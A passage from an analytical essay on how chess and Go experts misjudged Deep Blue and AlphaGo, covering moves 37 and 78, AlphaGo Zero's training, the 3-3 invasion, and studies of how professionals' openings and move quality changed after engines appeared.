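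In the sixth game Kasparov may have made the opposite mistake and expected too little of Deep Blue. On move 7 he allowed White to sacrifice a knight for a pawn, which was already known in opening theory to be very strong. Deep Blue played the sacrifice and won in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat, like The Independent at the time, believed that he had simply played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov said, in a 2018 article quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, that he allowed it on purpose. He reasoned that machines don't give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight, so he expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight. But Deep Blue's grandmasters had put the sacrifice into its opening book, so the machine did not have to calculate anything. If his account is true, then within eight days he had mistaken the machine's search for human judgement and also failed to anticipate the human knowledge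 in its opening book.

An expert who can't follow a machine's reasons for a move has to guess at them, and can overestimate the reasoning as easily as underestimate it. Experts can also misjudge a human opponent's moves, as the praise for Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo later showed, but they can assume that a person thinks roughly as they do.

Kasparov withdrew the central charge twenty years later in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). In a passage quoted in the forum thread, he writes that he was wrong about what mattered most and owes the Deep Blue team "an apology". He says the moves that crushed his morale in the second game were unique only for their time. He adds that within five years commercial engines on standard servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves and improve on some of them, and that the engine on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in under ten seconds.

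That removes Kasparov's reason for thinking that someone helped Deep Blue in 1997, which was that no machine could find such a move, though it doesn't prove that nobody did. In the passage, he bases his apology on the play of other engines, including one that he could run himself on the position he had lost. He doesn't cite the lost match or IBM's logs as grounds for it.

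## AlphaGo against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, 2015 to 2016

Kasparov withdrew his accusation against Deep Blue after engines anyone could run had matched its moves, but Go professionals in 2016 had no engine as strong as AlphaGo to consult. DeepMind did not release the program, and the British Go Association reported that Hassabis said after the Lee Sedol match that he had no concrete plans to do so. Players judged AlphaGo's moves from the records of ten formal games, their own analysis and whatever DeepMind told them about the program's evaluations.

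They also had little reason to expect much of a Go program. Before AlphaGo, computers usually played professionals with a handicap of about three or four stones, according to University of Alberta slides on the match (2016).

### How AlphaGo combined its networks and its search

AlphaGo's search makes up for a weakness in each of its two networks. The policy network goes by resemblance to human games and checks nothing, and the value network doesn't read ahead, so it can overlook a capture a few moves away. A single simulated continuation has four steps:

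1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already examined, each time taking the one with the highest Q + u.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the policy network gives every possible move there a probability.
3. The value network estimates the result, *v*. A much faster and cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, which gives a second result, *z*. The program combines them as V = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*.
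4. The program adds V to the average evaluation, Q, of every move on the path and raises each move's count of trials by one.

Silver and colleagues set λ at ½, which gives the two estimates equal weight.

Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, described its training in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. A user called yoyoma summarised the talk in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover (2016). The policy network trained for four weeks on 50 graphics processors, learning to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. It then became stronger by playing against itself for a week, and training the value network took another week.

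AlphaGo's search worked better with the first policy network, trained only on human games, than with the stronger one, trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because human moves cover a wider range of promising options, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move. The probabilities that guide the search therefore estimate what a strong amateur would play.

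Their influence fades as the search goes on. If one move has a probability of 30 per cent and another has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large, because u is proportional to P / (1 + N). After 2,999 trials, its bonus has fallen to that of the untried move, and the search continues to favour it only if its evaluations are good. Hassabis said during the Lee Sedol match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, and in the first game it took more than a minute over each move. That gave it time to try moves that hardly anyone would play, but much less time to examine an unlikely reply several moves later, because only a small share of the simulations reached that position.

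### The October games

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won three European championships in a row, played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. They played one formal game each morning, with an hour per player plus overtime, and AlphaGo won all five. AlphaGo won the faster, informal afternoon games 3–2, according to a University of Alberta course page.

The referee's report, Toby Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, describes serious errors by both players. In the third game AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return, and Manning called its move 60 "particularly crass". A quiet move should then have won the game for Fan. Instead he attacked too ambitiously, AlphaGo took advantage, and he made things worse with his next moves. He was so upset that he had to go out for a walk. AlphaGo had also made a mistake in the second game that Fan failed to exploit. Manning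 noticed that the program was not very aggressive unless it was behind.

Manning had expected Fan to win. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he said he couldn't tell from the moves alone which player was the computer. Fan compared AlphaGo to a wall. He said that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have taken it for a real person, a little strange but a very strong player.

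Other professionals judged AlphaGo from the game records alone. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings had not impressed him because they were too orthodox, and too simple for Black, who has to make up for komi. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says that experts saw a lack of awareness of the whole board in its play. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on four of the games for Manning's report, thought AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan but couldn't tell by how much. She doubted that it was ready to play the world's best.

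She was right to be cautious, because five wins over a weaker player show a program's minimum strength but not its maximum. AlphaGo's errors were better evidence of a limit, though only for the version that made them.

### What Lee Sedol predicted

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0, or maybe 4–1, according to NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Lee (2024) recalls in *8 years later* that he took the invitation for a casual experiment and thought he would win easily.

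Others gave AlphaGo a better chance when Nature asked them in January. Jonathan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the 1997 report on Deep Blue, thought a program might catch up with the top Go players within a year or two, but he would still have bet on the human in March because AlphaGo lacked experience. Hajin Lee, who had by then heard more about the program, gave each side a 50 per cent chance.

AlphaGo won 4–1. To expect a score of 5–0 or 4–1, a player has to think he will win about four games in five. If that had been true of Lee Sedol, the chance that he would win at most one game was

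0.2^5 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4 ≈ 0.007,

so his forecast was plainly wrong. Hajin Lee's holds up much better, since between two equal players the chance that a given one wins at most one game in five is 6/32, or 19 per cent. After the fifth game Lee Sedol still said he did not feel that AlphaGo was necessarily better than him. The score alone left some room for that view.

But Lee could have judged the October games correctly and still made a bad forecast, because DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo for another five months. By Huang's figures, a full round of training took about six weeks, so there was time for three. A graph in his Leiden talk showed the version that played Lee as three to four stones stronger than the one that played Fan. Another poster in the forum thread estimated the gap between 1 dan and 9 dan professionals at about three stones. If the March version was only somewhat stronger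 than Lee, the October version was much weaker than him, and he might have beaten it 5–0.

Huang's gap may be too large if it comes from games between versions of one program, because the newer version could be winning partly by exploiting weaknesses that a human opponent would never find. But even half that gap would have been an enormous improvement for a professional in five months, and professionals were the only opponents Lee had ever had to forecast. Lee seems mostly to have underestimated how fast a program can improve. Schaeffer allowed for improvement but expected it to take longer.

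Underestimating AlphaGo probably also affected how Lee played. In the first game he chose an unusual opening, which Redmond thought was meant to take the game outside the program's database. AlphaGo had no such database, and Lee got into trouble in a position he didn't know well himself. AlphaGo's move 102 later surprised him. Redmond had expected it, and thought Lee might not have looked for it because he wasn't treating AlphaGo like a top human player. The program also started a fight early, which it had rarely done against Fan Hui in October. After his second loss, Lee said he would try to win at least one game.

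### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March, and its moves were strange from the start. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explains why two of them were odd. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals always extend first, and played at the top. Move 15 was a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart, which players normally save for much later. According to the Shanghai news site Shine, one commentator said he had never seen move 13 in a human game, and another thought that AlphaGo's odd moves were perhaps mistakes and that Lee was slightly ahead.

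AlphaGo played move 37, the fifth-line shoulder hit, at P10 on the right side of the board. According to traditional teaching, it let Lee take too much territory along the edge.

Lee answered at P11 instead of taking the territory on offer. University at Buffalo's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* explains that he felt he had to defend the area above. He thought for 12 to 15 minutes before playing the move, depending on the account.

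The best evidence of the live reaction concerns the English broadcast. Redmond, who was commentating with Chris Garlock of the American Go Association, said the next day that the move had really surprised him and that he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes one of the match commentators as saying "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking his screens for a mistake. He seems to have suspected an error in relaying the move more than an error by AlphaGo.

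Later accounts describe a harsher reaction. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun repeated this the same week, but in an article about Hassabis's post, so it is weak evidence of what Korean commentators said live. For China there is only a rumour from the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, where a user called Shenoute had read that one move made Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, and his colleagues laugh. Shenoute mentions this straight after the shoulder hit, without clearly saying that it was the same move. The surprise is well documented, but the claim that professionals dismissed the move rests mainly on later accounts.

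The best-known figure about move 37 is a probability of about one in ten thousand, which Redmond said one of the programmers found by looking the move up in AlphaGo's files. Fan Hui explains in the Google Arts & Culture article that this was the chance of a player selecting the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says only that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that it would work. If the network had learned mainly from strong amateurs, as Huang described, the figure doesn't quite measure how likely a professional was to play the move.

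Fan attributes the move to AlphaGo's freedom from human tradition and says that the program learned the game for itself. That description fits later versions better, because in the version that played Lee, the search had to override a policy network trained on human games. Redmond was more accurate when he said that AlphaGo can match patterns but can also "think itself out of that".

Fan changed his mind about AlphaGo more than once. Before October 2015 he had found it unthinkable that a program would beat him, and after losing he worried about the future of the game. Garlock (2016) reports in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that by September 2016 Fan was analysing the match for DeepMind with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another 9-dan professional. In their commentary on the fifth game in *Challenge Match*, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) write that nobody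 had imagined AlphaGo's move 40, but that everyone agreed it was right once they saw it. An expert can apparently recognise a good move without being able to come up with it, at least when there is already good reason to trust the player.

Opinion on move 37 changed just as quickly. On the day of the game, Kierulf called the shoulder hit creative and argued that it made AlphaGo's odd early moves work together, leaving Black with ten points of territory at the bottom. A day later, Redmond described the whole game as exquisite. But both commented after AlphaGo had won. At the press conference, Redmond had praised AlphaGo for making innovative, dangerous-looking moves work, which is partly a judgement about the result.

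Hassabis calls the move decisive. He writes that the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it a hundred or so moves later, and he takes this as a sign of incredible foresight. But no search could have followed the game that far in any detail, so AlphaGo must have relied on a general estimate that the stone would be useful.

Professionals who followed the game also described it differently. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then fell behind after a few slack moves. Around move 150, another 9-dan commentator, Kim Myungwan, said Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a certain fight at the top. The University at Buffalo page cites expert commentary that Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move did not win the game. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. In none of these accounts did the shoulder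 hit decide the game, and the experts disagreed about whether Lee had made mistakes.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives clearer evidence about the move itself. It analysed the game with KataGo, an engine DeepMind did not build. KataGo would have made one more exchange before playing the same move. This makes AlphaGo's timing slightly doubtful but confirms the idea, without relying on AlphaGo's own evaluation or its win.

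Move 37 owes its fame much more to AlphaGo's win than to the surprise it caused. If Lee had won the second game, commentators would have had little reason to look again at the move, a shoulder hit, and people might now remember it as one of the program's oddities, even though it would have been just as good. The surprise did impress Lee during the game. Google DeepMind's page quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

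### Winning chance against margin

Players also judged some of AlphaGo's moves to be errors because they looked too safe or gave up points for nothing. Some of these moves can be explained by the fact that AlphaGo chose moves for the likelihood of winning rather than the size of the win. This makes little difference in a close game, where one more point may decide the result, but it matters when a player is well ahead and can give up three points to remove the opponent's last chance of a complicated fight.

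In the fifth game, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chance had reached 84 per cent by move 90. AlphaGo then did not protect its territory in the centre, and at move 100 it played a solid one-space jump. Fan took the jump as a sign that the program's evaluation was very high. The estimate was 86 per cent at move 106 and 92 per cent at move 144, although the lead in points was small.

The same preference led to a stranger result in May 2017, when five Chinese professionals played as a team against a later version of AlphaGo. Near the end, they set a trap that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo gave them much more than that, according to *AlphaGo*, a page of game records at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science. AlphaGo still won because it was so far ahead.

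This explanation is correct, but people can also use it to excuse any mistake by a program that goes on to win. Move 58 of the fifth game is a good test. AlphaGo, playing White, was in a difficult fight, and many live commentators had already found a continuation that caused Black problems. AlphaGo made a different exchange, and its group of stones died. This seems to be the "initial big mistake" that Hassabis mentioned in a post quoted in Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016). Redmond estimated that AlphaGo lost only about five points through its early mistake.

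When Fan studied AlphaGo's data, he found that its estimate of White's chance of winning had barely changed at move 58. He still thought the move foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but White was not behind. The dead stones also stopped Black's refutation from working, so White could make a very large gain at move 60 with a move that would have failed earlier. The estimate rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to more than 70 per cent by move 68. Part of the 56 per cent probably came from having White, which AlphaGo preferred.

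A steady estimate shows only that AlphaGo detected no drop in its chance of winning. Two days earlier, in the fourth game, its estimate had stayed high for several moves after a real mistake. Fan acknowledges that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the fifth game here. If so, the move was a mistake even when judged by its effect on the chance of winning, though not a serious one.

AlphaGo's apparent blunder may have done Lee more harm, because he misjudged it. Fan thinks the unexpected gain gave Lee a false sense of superiority, which led him at move 79 to retreat and secure his stones when he should have extended into the centre. Fan guessed that Lee would have extended in about nine games out of ten. After AlphaGo replied, its estimate of its chance of winning rose to 76 per cent. Fan could only infer Lee's state of mind from his face and his moves.

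Some commentators felt that Lee's invasion at move 69 went too deep, but AlphaGo selected the same point in its analysis. Many also thought his move 143 was too passive, and AlphaGo's analysis supported that criticism.

### Move 78

Lee's only win came in the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large area in the centre and held a strong position. At move 78 Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones at L11, close to the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee broke up its central area.

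In posts reprinted in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* (2016), Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's mistake was at move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at around 70 per cent. The estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87. He added that when he said AlphaGo "thought" or "realised" something, he meant only the output of that network.

AlphaGo then began to play moves that made no sense. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. Maximising the chance of winning can lead to such moves. A human who is slightly behind tries to stay close and waits for an error, but a program that counts only wins gains nothing from losing by less. If every sound move seems to lose, it may choose a bad one that wins if the opponent fails to answer. Lee answered accurately,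 even in overtime, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

Professionals praised the wedge at once. Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016). An Younggil, a Korean professional quoted by the blogger Keith Lyons, thought the whole game was a masterpiece and Lee's play after move 78 was perfect. Another commentator spoke of "the hand of god". Google DeepMind put the probability of the move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

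Doubts about the wedge also appeared within days. A few hours after the game, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, reported a general consensus that the wedge was the winning move. Others there were soon discussing a reply at L10, directly below Lee's stone, which threatens to capture it. One user, Solomon, insisted that this was stronger than AlphaGo's actual reply. Another had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie had both found continuations that favoured Lee, and asked whether anyone knew them.

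Engine analysis supports the sceptics. Huang said in June 2016 that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly, and yoyoma understood that more training had been enough to fix the problem. Huang said the original mistake may have happened because the right answer was too deep in the search, or because the training positions included too few like this one. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) tested the game with KataGo, which also kept a comfortable lead after the wedge. Although neither result is a proof like those from an endgame database, two engines from different developers now handle the move.

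Lee could still have been right to play it. Suppose that his best ordinary move gave him a winning chance *b*, that the wedge gave him *w* after the correct reply and *h* after a wrong one, and that AlphaGo would go wrong with probability *q*. The wedge was the better choice if

*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *w* > *b*.

As an invented example, Lee's chance of winning might be 30 per cent without the gamble (*b*), 20 per cent if he gambled and AlphaGo replied correctly (*w*), and 80 per cent if he gambled and it replied wrongly (*h*). The gamble would then improve his chances if AlphaGo went wrong more than one time in six. An engine that finds the correct reply reports a value close to *w*, which is too low for judging a gamble against an opponent that might miss that reply. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee said after the game he had found weaknesses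 in the program. That does not establish whether he had one of them in mind at move 78.

The professionals who called the wedge brilliant were therefore right that it was hard to answer, but those who thought it won by force were probably wrong. Their praise had followed the result of the game, as it had with move 37. The later analysis has barely changed the reputation of move 78. In March 2026, Kyunghyang Shinmun still wrote that it was widely regarded as a divine move.

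## Go professionals revise their opening theory, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 professionals argued about individual moves from a handful of AlphaGo's games. Over the New Year they got sixty more games to study, and some began to doubt their opening theory as a whole.

### Master and Ke Jie

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an unknown player using the names Magister and Master played leading professionals in fast games on the Go servers Tygem and Fox. CGTN's *Who's next?* reported that it won 60 games and that one more ended in a draw because the network connection dropped. It beat Ke Jie and, according to IBTimes UK, Park Jung-hwan and Iyama Yuta, who were ranked third and fifth in the world. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first human who could beat it. On 4 January Hassabis confirmed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo, now usually called Master.

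On 31 December, after his first two losses, Ke Jie wrote on the social network Weibo that humans had spent thousands of years on Go and that computers had now shown them to be "all wrong". He thought nobody was even close to knowing the basics (Quartz's translation), and he urged players to learn from computers. Fortune (2017) quoted a post in which Gu Li asked what players should do when they find that their earlier judgements were all wrong.

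Short time limits hurt people more than they hurt a program. Even so, professionals with a 5 per cent chance of winning each game would have lost all 60 less than one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Master was clearly far stronger at that speed, but the results were much weaker evidence about the quality of its openings.

In May 2017 Ke played three games at normal speed against much the same version in Wuzhen, China. He opened the first on the 3-3 point of an empty corner, on the third line from each edge. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, note that players rarely opened this way but that AlphaGo favoured it. Ke lost this game by half a point. He lost the match with his second defeat, reported in Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017), and then lost the third game. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and published 50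 games it had played against itself. The former world champion Shi Yue said they were how he imagined "games from far in the future".

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind had first trained Master on human games, so its play was not an independent test of human theory. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It also used one neural network instead of two, and it didn't play positions out to the end with a fast, crude policy (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

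The technical paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describes the training. For each position, the network gives a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of who will win. A search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from those. When the game ends, the winner is known, and this is recorded as *z* (+1 or −1). DeepMind then adjusts the network to reduce

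(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within its first 24 hours of training.

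AlphaGo Zero's openings don't support Ke's claim that humans were all wrong. During training it found five common human joseki (standard corner sequences that players regard as fair to both sides) without having seen a human game. It later preferred variations that were new to professionals. A program's preferences in mid-training aren't reliable, though, and the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often at ten hours contained a weak move.

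Strong engines can also evaluate the same position differently. The forum user Uberdude, in *AlphaGo Zero*, found one corner sequence in eight of 20 published games between AlphaGo Zero and Master. AlphaGo Zero always played the same side of it, so each engine apparently evaluated its own side as at least equal. Uberdude could find no professional game with the sequence. AlphaGo Zero won seven of the eight games, but that is close to its overall win rate against Master, so the wins don't show which engine evaluated the corner correctly.

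### The teaching tool

On 11 December 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, a free website that let players look up AlphaGo's evaluations of openings. It covered 6,000 popular opening sequences, with data from 231,000 human games and 75 games between AlphaGo and people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017). AlphaGo spent about ten minutes, or 10 million simulations, on each evaluation and extended every opening by 20 moves, which produced a tree of about 370,000 positions, according to a post by Aja Huang that the forum user pookpooi reproduced in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*. The evaluations came from the Master version of AlphaGo, not the stronger AlphaGo Zero, because of *Nature*'s publication schedule.

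Ke Jie responded that he would learn the game from scratch. Chang Hao, another world champion, was more reserved and told players that the tool might not be the "standard answer", as Yicai Global reported.

His caution was sensible. One user in the forum thread had the impression that common human moves scored only about one percentage point below AlphaGo's first choice, and another thought that even a four-point gap was within the margin of error. These were amateurs' first impressions, but if they were right, many traditional openings were nearly as good as AlphaGo's. The tool also included no explanations and no replies to moves outside its tree, so players often couldn't use it to test an apparent refutation.

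### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

One reversal shows in detail what professionals had got wrong. Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point, or star point, at D4 in the lower left corner. Black invades at C3, diagonally below it. White blocks, and after a few more moves Black has the corner territory while White has a wall facing the rest of the board. In the textbook sequence, Black then plays D2, White blocks at E2, Black connects at C2, and White protects the wall with a stone at F3.

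Players had long considered this a poor trade for Black early in the game. Black gets the corner and can make the next move elsewhere, but White has sealed Black in. resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021) explains that the stone at F3 also covers a point where Black could have cut White's stones apart, and makes it hard for Black to achieve anything along the lower side. Beginners invaded early anyway. Professionals treated the move as taboo and thought it petty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Go’s ‘SamSam’*. Lin's (2017) review for the European Go Federation, *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, adds that professionals accepted the invasion only when neither of the usual approaches to the corner was good, for example because White had already extended on both sides.

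Master invaded but left out the last four moves of the old sequence and played elsewhere. Black's corner is not completely secure, but Black can still save the stones if White attacks. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, point out that Black can either escape along the left side or finish the old sequence later. An extra move in the corner is therefore slow for both players. White's wall lacks the stone at F3 and keeps its weakness, and Black can use the free turn to place a stone that limits the wall's value.

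Players had been right that the finished position favored White, and Lin writes that they still thought White's wall far superior to Black's corner after the full sequence. But they had wrongly assumed that the invasion had to include the last four moves. That exchange gave White the stone at F3 in return for safety that Black didn't yet need, but it seemed to lose nothing because White had to answer both of Black's moves. Lin calls this a blind spot and says that everyone who had learned the joseki would have played the exchange automatically.

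Professionals could hardly have found this error from the results of human games, because they rarely invaded early, and if those who did always played the exchange, there were no games without it to compare. A player who remembers a corner sequence as one unit, as Chase and Simon's chess master remembered groups of pieces, also has little reason to question its last four moves.

Defenders also changed their play. White had traditionally extended along the side, which led to the strong wall, but this extension largely disappeared from top-level openings once Black stopped completing the exchange. White now has several better replies. One is the double hane, which bends around Black's stones twice and takes back the corner, but gives Black a strong outside shape and the next free move. In another, Black keeps the corner, and White gets outside influence and the next free move.

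Professionals took up the early invasion within months, although Master had played it in only two of its 60 games, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. Michael Redmond recalled in AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017) that even those two invasions were shocking. Baker and Fan reported in April that at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game.

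Late that month Li Zhe, a Chinese 6-dan professional, invaded at move 7. His own reason was that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base, the space near the edge that a group needs to live. The wall can then become a target. Lin followed this idea through Li's game and concluded that by move 25 nobody could confidently call the wall stronger than the black stones splitting it from the rest of the side. So Li had developed the idea well beyond what Master had shown.

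Ke Jie then invaded in almost every official game for several weeks, once as early as move 6, and built up a winning streak that ended in a game in which he didn't invade. The streak is weak evidence for the move, because Ke was the best human player in the world and won most of his games with any opening.

DeepMind's self-play games gave better evidence. Redmond counted about 40 early 3-3 invasions in the 50 games. AlphaGo Zero provided an independent check because it learned without human games. After 47 hours of training, it played the 3-3 invasion more often than any other corner sequence, though it later switched to a new variation. None of this made the older approach moves bad. In May 2017, Lin thought the invasion had become a real option but that it was too early to say more.

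### A joseki downgraded and a joseki restored

Other joseki lost favour without being refuted. In one common sequence, Black approaches a star-point stone from the side, White answers with a low extension on the other side, and Black slides into the corner along the second line. Teachers long taught beginners this slide because the result is simple. According to resigning in sente's *4-4 Low Approach* (2021), engines prefer an attachment early in the game, with Black playing directly against one of White's stones. The article criticises the many amateurs who now attach automatically "because the AI says it's better", since the right choice depends on the rest of the board. A user in the forum thread *4-4 attach joseki according to Yeonwoo* noted that AlphaGo sometimes played the slide.

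Engines also brought some human sequences back into favour. One was the attach-and-extend joseki, in which the owner of the star-point stone, here Black, attaches to the approaching stone and then extends. In *Attach extend joseki*, the forum user Knotwilg (2019), a self-described docile amateur, wrote that it had never felt bad to him, though he had hardly ever played it except to build a large framework. By 2019, engines rated it as good for Black.

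Uberdude replied in Knotwilg's thread that he had always doubted the case against it. He used a traditional Go method, which is to reach the same final position by a different order of moves and see whether any of them look foolish. In this order, one of White's traditional moves became a terrible exchange that gave Black a solid corner. Engines usually answer Black's extension differently. If Uberdude is right, human players misjudged this joseki much as they had misjudged the 3-3 invasion, by taking a bad exchange for granted.

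These are amateurs' accounts of a few corners. To find out how widely professionals changed their openings, researchers had to count.

### What professionals played from 2003 to 2021

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. It defines a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. It compares play before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong Go engine available to the public.

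The patterns most popular before 2017 quickly went out of use. The most common pattern of the later period had almost never occurred before, and it rose to 18.7 per cent of all patterns. The combined share of each year's four most common patterns rose from 8–13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent.

A second measure takes in every pattern. If *s*ᵢ is the share of pattern *i*, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is

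H = Σ *s*ᵢ².

The index H equals 1/*n* when *n* patterns are equally common. Choi and colleagues found that H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Before 2017, the top tenth of professionals in each year's rankings used about the same variety of patterns as the bottom tenth. Afterwards variety fell in both groups, but more among the top players. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those the top group played and 52.6 per cent of those the bottom group played. The same patterns had made up 4 per cent or less in both groups in 2003, but that comparison exaggerates the loss of variety, because patterns chosen for their popularity in 2021 are likely to look rare in 2003. The share of each year's four most popular patterns avoids this problem, and it still roughly tripled.

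Choi and colleagues' definition of a pattern also excludes sequences in which the players did not alternate, although leaving a corner early to play elsewhere is central to the new style. In Lin's numbering, AlphaGo omitted the exchange at moves 9 to 12 of the old invasion, so an eight-move pattern might not distinguish the old version from the new one. Choi and colleagues did repeat their analysis with ten moves.

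The study has no comparison group, since there was no separate group of professionals without engines. Engines are still the likely cause of the change, because play had been stable for about 14 years and then shifted abruptly, just as engines became available, to patterns that professionals had rarely used. It is harder to tell whether the new patterns were better or just fashionable.

### Fashion or better play

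Professionals had plenty of reasons to copy one another. If everyone else has studied a joseki, a player who hasn't is at a disadvantage, even if the joseki is no better than the one it replaced. In an interview translated in pookpooi's thread, Ke Jie complained after a tournament in December 2017 that his opponent had memorized the variations in DeepMind's tool. Ke had been ahead of the others in the opening but had lost that lead. In the fifth game of the match, he deliberately avoided AlphaGo's lines and played another engine's moves and his own ideas, but he was unhappy with the result.

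His complaint shows that memorising the tool's lines was enough to remove his lead, but not that the opponent understood them. Hu Yuqing, a strong player interviewed by Xinmin Weekly (2026), says that nearly all professionals prepare openings with engines, but that amateurs of 4 dan and below often find the engines' win probabilities and recommended moves hard to understand.

Choi and colleagues explain the gap between top and bottom professionals similarly. They think stronger players converged more because they better understood the engines' recommendations and how to continue afterwards. That is plausible, but top players may also have prepared more thoroughly, or had more to lose from a small disadvantage against opponents who could exploit it. The study can't separate these explanations because it only counts which moves people played.

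The paper gives one direct argument that the changes were not just fashion. Joseki are supposed to leave both players with equal chances, and when an engine evaluated the patterns, the win probability fluctuated less in the new ones than in the old. By that measure, the new patterns are fairer. But players had learned their new openings from engines, so an engine would tend to rate them favorably even where engines were mistaken.

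AlphaGo Zero learned to play the 3-3 invasion without human games, which makes it less likely that the invasion is a shared mistake. It is weaker support for every other pattern that professionals adopted. Engines also measure balance between players of their own strength. A user in the forum thread on the teaching tool argued that if exploiting an old opening takes a player three stones stronger than the best human, professionals lose little by continuing to play it against each other.

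Results of human games can't easily settle the matter. Estimating a win rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 games.

Before 2017 the four most common patterns together never exceeded 13 per cent of the yearly total, so no single pattern came near that share. If the old joseki were typically about a point worse, professionals could have played them for decades without the difference showing in their results. Studies of the quality of professionals' individual moves, which rose after AlphaGo, provide better evidence on whether they improved.

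Some choices are probably fashion. According to a poster in the forum thread *AI theory poser*, engines reject certain early pincers, moves that squeeze an approaching stone from the other side, but estimate that they lose only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Professionals still play them. The poster attributes this to fashion and says such a small loss doesn't matter, especially when the pincer surprises an unprepared opponent.

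## What taught Go professionals: the games or the analysis

Counting openings can show that professionals changed their play, but not that they improved. To measure improvement, researchers had to grade individual moves, and from 2020 on two groups used engines to do this. Their results are also evidence about whether players learned from AlphaGo's games or from engine analysis. The published games showed professionals how a superhuman player played. Later open-source engines let them enter any position and see an evaluation of each move and the predicted continuation.

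### The Human-AI Gap

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a measure they call the Human-AI Gap. It is the win probability a player loses by playing their own move instead of the engine's choice, as the engine estimates it. For move *k*,

Δ*ₖ* = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of that player's chance of winning.

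If the engine gives a player a 54 per cent chance of winning after its own choice and 51 per cent after the move the player made, the gap is 3 percentage points, even though the player is still ahead. The gap is zero if the player finds the engine's move. A simpler measure, the share of moves that match the engine's, would count this small loss and a game-losing blunder equally as mismatches.

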